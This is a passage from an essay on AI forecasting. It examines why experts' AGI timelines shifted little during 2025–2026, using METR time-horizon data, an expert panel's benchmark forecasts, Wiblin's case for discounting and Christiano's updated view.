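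### Why did timelines move so little?

People who hardly changed their AGI dates may have been right to discount the new results, or they may have failed to learn from them. The significance of a change depends partly on how far away the forecaster's date was. Kokotajlo's median moved by less than a year and a half, but it had been only about four years away, so the shift was not minor. The panel's average rise of 0.2 to 0.4 levels over nine months is a better example of a small change.

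Wiblin makes a good case for discounting. He sorted the evidence of early 2026 by whether it had surprised him. The rise in METR's time horizons was impressive, but it continued the trend he already expected, so he didn't update on it. The arrival of useful AI agents about a year early did surprise him, as did AI companies' revenue growth. He also thinks time horizons exaggerate how close AI is to replacing workers. The tasks are clearly specified, and the people METR timed were new to the code, so an employee who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds at half of a set of tasks always solves about a third of them and never solves another third.

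Results on messier work also support his view, at least as of July 2026. An AI managing a café in Stockholm ran the café's bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models' results rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 within a year, but the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. If AGI depends mainly on work of this kind, a large surprise on a programming benchmark should have a Bayes factor close to 1 for AGI's arrival date.

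The evidence for a failure to learn comes mostly from the panel's benchmark forecasts. LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard section to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, almost five years earlier than expected. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

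A reader replied that this 33% meant five problems out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 raised the number that AI could solve by only two. The small sample weakens the result, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 only about 5% of the time (calculated, assuming the problems are independent).

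The panel's next forecast in this area also looks low. In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The experts' median implied a doubling about every seven months. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI had calculated from METR's data, the horizon would have reached six hours by December. (The seven months and the six hours are calculated here.) Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, so panelists could have known that a stronger model had yet to be measured.

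The questions were only about benchmark scores, so doubts about what benchmarks mean can't justify these errors. The panel seems to have learned too slowly how fast scores rise. It's harder to tell whether the panel also learned too slowly about AGI, for the reasons Wiblin gives.

Research outside AI makes it plausible that people under-react to big releases. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. If the same holds for AI, we should expect people to get too excited about minor news and to revise their views too little after results like GPT-5.2's. But we can apply the finding only if we already know that the evidence is strong, which Wiblin and others dispute for AGI.

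Christiano had planned to update only cautiously on an Olympiad medal, but he called the accumulated evidence strong. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Wiblin, he placed current progress at around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. That forecast gave progress at least this fast a probability of about 10%, which is a surprisal of about 3.3 bits. He added that transformative AI within one to four years was consistent with existing trends, and that there was no longer any strong quantitative indicator that it wasn't coming soon.
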